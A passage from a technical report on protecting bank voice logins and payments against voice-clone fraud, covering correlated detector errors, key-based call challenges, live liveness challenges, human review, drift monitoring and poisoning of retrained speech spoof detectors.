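Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the assumption that versions fail independently proved untenable, and that the actual dependence is hard to measure. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply this kind of probabilistic reasoning to layers of defence against attackers in *Redundancy and diversity in security*.

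Dependence between checks can also help the defender. Far fewer altered fakes passed both LCNN and Amazon's Voice ID than would be expected if the results were independent. Kassis and Hengartner's tests of the detector SSNet showed the opposite. SSNet accepted 61.8% of the altered fakes, so about 40% would have passed both it and Voice ID if the results had been independent, but reversing the formula for repeated attempts gives about 47%. A bank therefore has to send the same fakes through its complete login and count how many pass every check.

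The random phrase does not solve this problem, because a good clone is likely to pass both the verifier and the speech recogniser.

### Evidence from outside the voice

A bank can get more independent evidence from the device and the call. A familiar phone in its usual location suggests that the caller is genuine, but caller ID is weak evidence because callers can forge it. A secret key stored on the customer's phone provides much stronger evidence. *CallShield* (2026) sends a new random challenge during each call, and the caller's device uses the key to compute a reply. Both messages are carried as a watermark in the call's audio. An attacker with a perfect voice clone still can't compute the reply without the key, or reuse an old one, because the challenge changes with each call.

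*ChaRVoC* (2026) combines a secret key with voice recognition and a changing challenge, and takes 3.18 seconds per login. Key-based checks don't help if a thief has the unlocked phone or a fraudster persuades the customer to approve a payment. They also exclude customers whose phones can't run the software, so the bank needs another way to verify them.

A bank can protect individual payments by confirming them through a second channel. For example, its app can show the customer the amount and recipient and ask for approval. A code sent over the phone network is weaker. NIST classes this method as restricted, and it doesn't count codes that people type in as resistant to phishing, because a fraudster can trick someone into revealing a code and then use it.

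A fraud at Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, illustrates why the bank also has to choose the second channel itself. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which cites two unnamed sources, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message in February that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to arrange transfers totalling €95 million, of which authorities later recovered about €53 million. Both banks declined to comment.

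The fraudsters controlled both the message and the call that confirmed it. They persuaded a person with authority over payments, so they did not need to pass a voice login. Reuters mentions no detector on the call. A callback to a number already on file, or a rule requiring separate approval of large transfers, could have interrupted the fraud without analysing the voice.

### Challenges during a live call

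A live challenge asks the caller to do something that a voice converter handles badly, such as whispering or speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) recorded 100 people performing 20 such tasks and made 1.6 million fakes from the recordings. Their automatic measure of speech quality achieved an AUC of 0.56 on ordinary speech, little better than chance, and 0.887 with the best challenges. A dedicated spoof detector might have done better on the ordinary speech, so challenges may add less to a modern system.

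On a smaller, harder set with equal numbers of genuine and fake clips, the machine was right 87.7% of the time. If it were equally accurate on both classes and the bank challenged every caller in the earlier call-centre example, about 12,300 of the 99,900 genuine callers would fail. Challenging only the 1,097 callers the detector had flagged would be more practical. If the two checks' errors were unrelated, 86 of the 98 flagged fakes and 123 of the 999 flagged genuine callers would fail the challenge. About 41% of the callers who failed both checks would then be fake, compared with 9% of those flagged by the detector alone.

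Challenges can stop working as voice converters improve. The converter that Mittal and colleagues used defeated six of the nine challenges in an earlier system. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) found a similar weakness in video calls, where some gestures helped little or not at all against live face swaps. A bank has to retest its challenges against new tools and offer an alternative to callers who cannot whisper or are in a noisy place.

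*Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the vendors Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous fraud detection to calls. Checking the voice throughout a call could catch someone who switches to a clone after the opening check, but false alarms add up as they do over a long clip. If each four-second window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 14% of genuine ten-minute calls would trigger at least one across their 150 windows. A single alarm should therefore prompt another check, such as a confirmation in the app, instead of ending the call.

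### Human review and appeal

Mittal and colleagues propose that the service accept the machine's confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a person. Their experiments suggest that this person needs more than the audio. Listeners alone were 72.6% accurate. With the machine's advice they reached 79.4%, and letting the machine decide whenever the listeners were unsure raised this to 84.5%, still below the 87.7% the machine achieved alone.

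The machine's advice corrected 45.4% of listeners' mistakes when the machine was right, but misled them in 29.8% of cases when it was wrong, so a reviewer should record an opinion before seeing the machine's verdict. Mittal and colleagues found that people's errors did not correlate strongly with the machine's, but an earlier listening study found that people and a RawNet2 detector had similar strengths and weaknesses. An operator therefore can't assume that a reviewer will catch the fakes its own detector misses.

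An appeal should bring in new evidence, such as the original file, a callback or proof of where the recording came from. It must not reveal the score or the failed check to an unidentified caller, since an attacker could use either in the next attempt. A bank can give the reason once the customer has proved their identity another way.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the operator usually doesn't know which incoming recordings are fake, so it cannot calculate error rates from ordinary traffic. It can still monitor the distribution of scores for drift, whether gradual or sudden. To interpret that drift, it can send the same few hundred labelled files through the live endpoint every day. If their scores change, something in the service has changed, perhaps a library that resamples the audio. If their scores stay the same while scores for customers' recordings change, the incoming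 audio has changed, perhaps because of a new phone codec or a wave of fakes. The test files should stay secret and out of the training data.

Neither method will reliably find fakes that the detector accepts. In the call-centre example, the detector missed two fakes among 98,903 accepted calls. A random review of 1,000 accepted calls would have only about a 2% chance of including either. The operator needs confirmed fraud reports and test fakes that it makes with each new voice generator. If the detector catches all 300 test fakes from one generator, the operator can be 95% confident that its miss rate for similar fakes is below about 1%.

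The operator should log every verdict with the threshold and the versions of the model, decoder and preprocessing. If it later finds that one version misses a certain kind of fake, it can identify the verdicts that may have been wrong and tell the customers who relied on them.

Retraining on live traffic exposes the next model to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) examines this threat for detectors of live speech. If a service uses its own verdicts as labels, every fake it misses becomes a training example labelled genuine. The operator should train only on recordings whose labels it has confirmed by other means, and limit how many come from any one account. It can then run the new model alongside the old one without acting on the new model's verdicts, and keep the old one ready in case the new one does worse.

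The operator should also decide in advance when to withdraw the detector, for example if it misses more than a set share of fakes from a widely available generator. NIST's rules for restricted login methods are a useful model. They require agencies to offer an unrestricted alternative, explain the risks to users and prepare a migration plan in case the method becomes unacceptable.

A service that switches the detector off must not then accept every caller who passes the remaining voice checks. A bank with 20,000 voice logins a day would need 1,333 hours of staff time daily to replace them with four-minute conversations, so it needs an automatic alternative, such as confirmation in its app. It should test this alternative on a small share of customers before an emergency.
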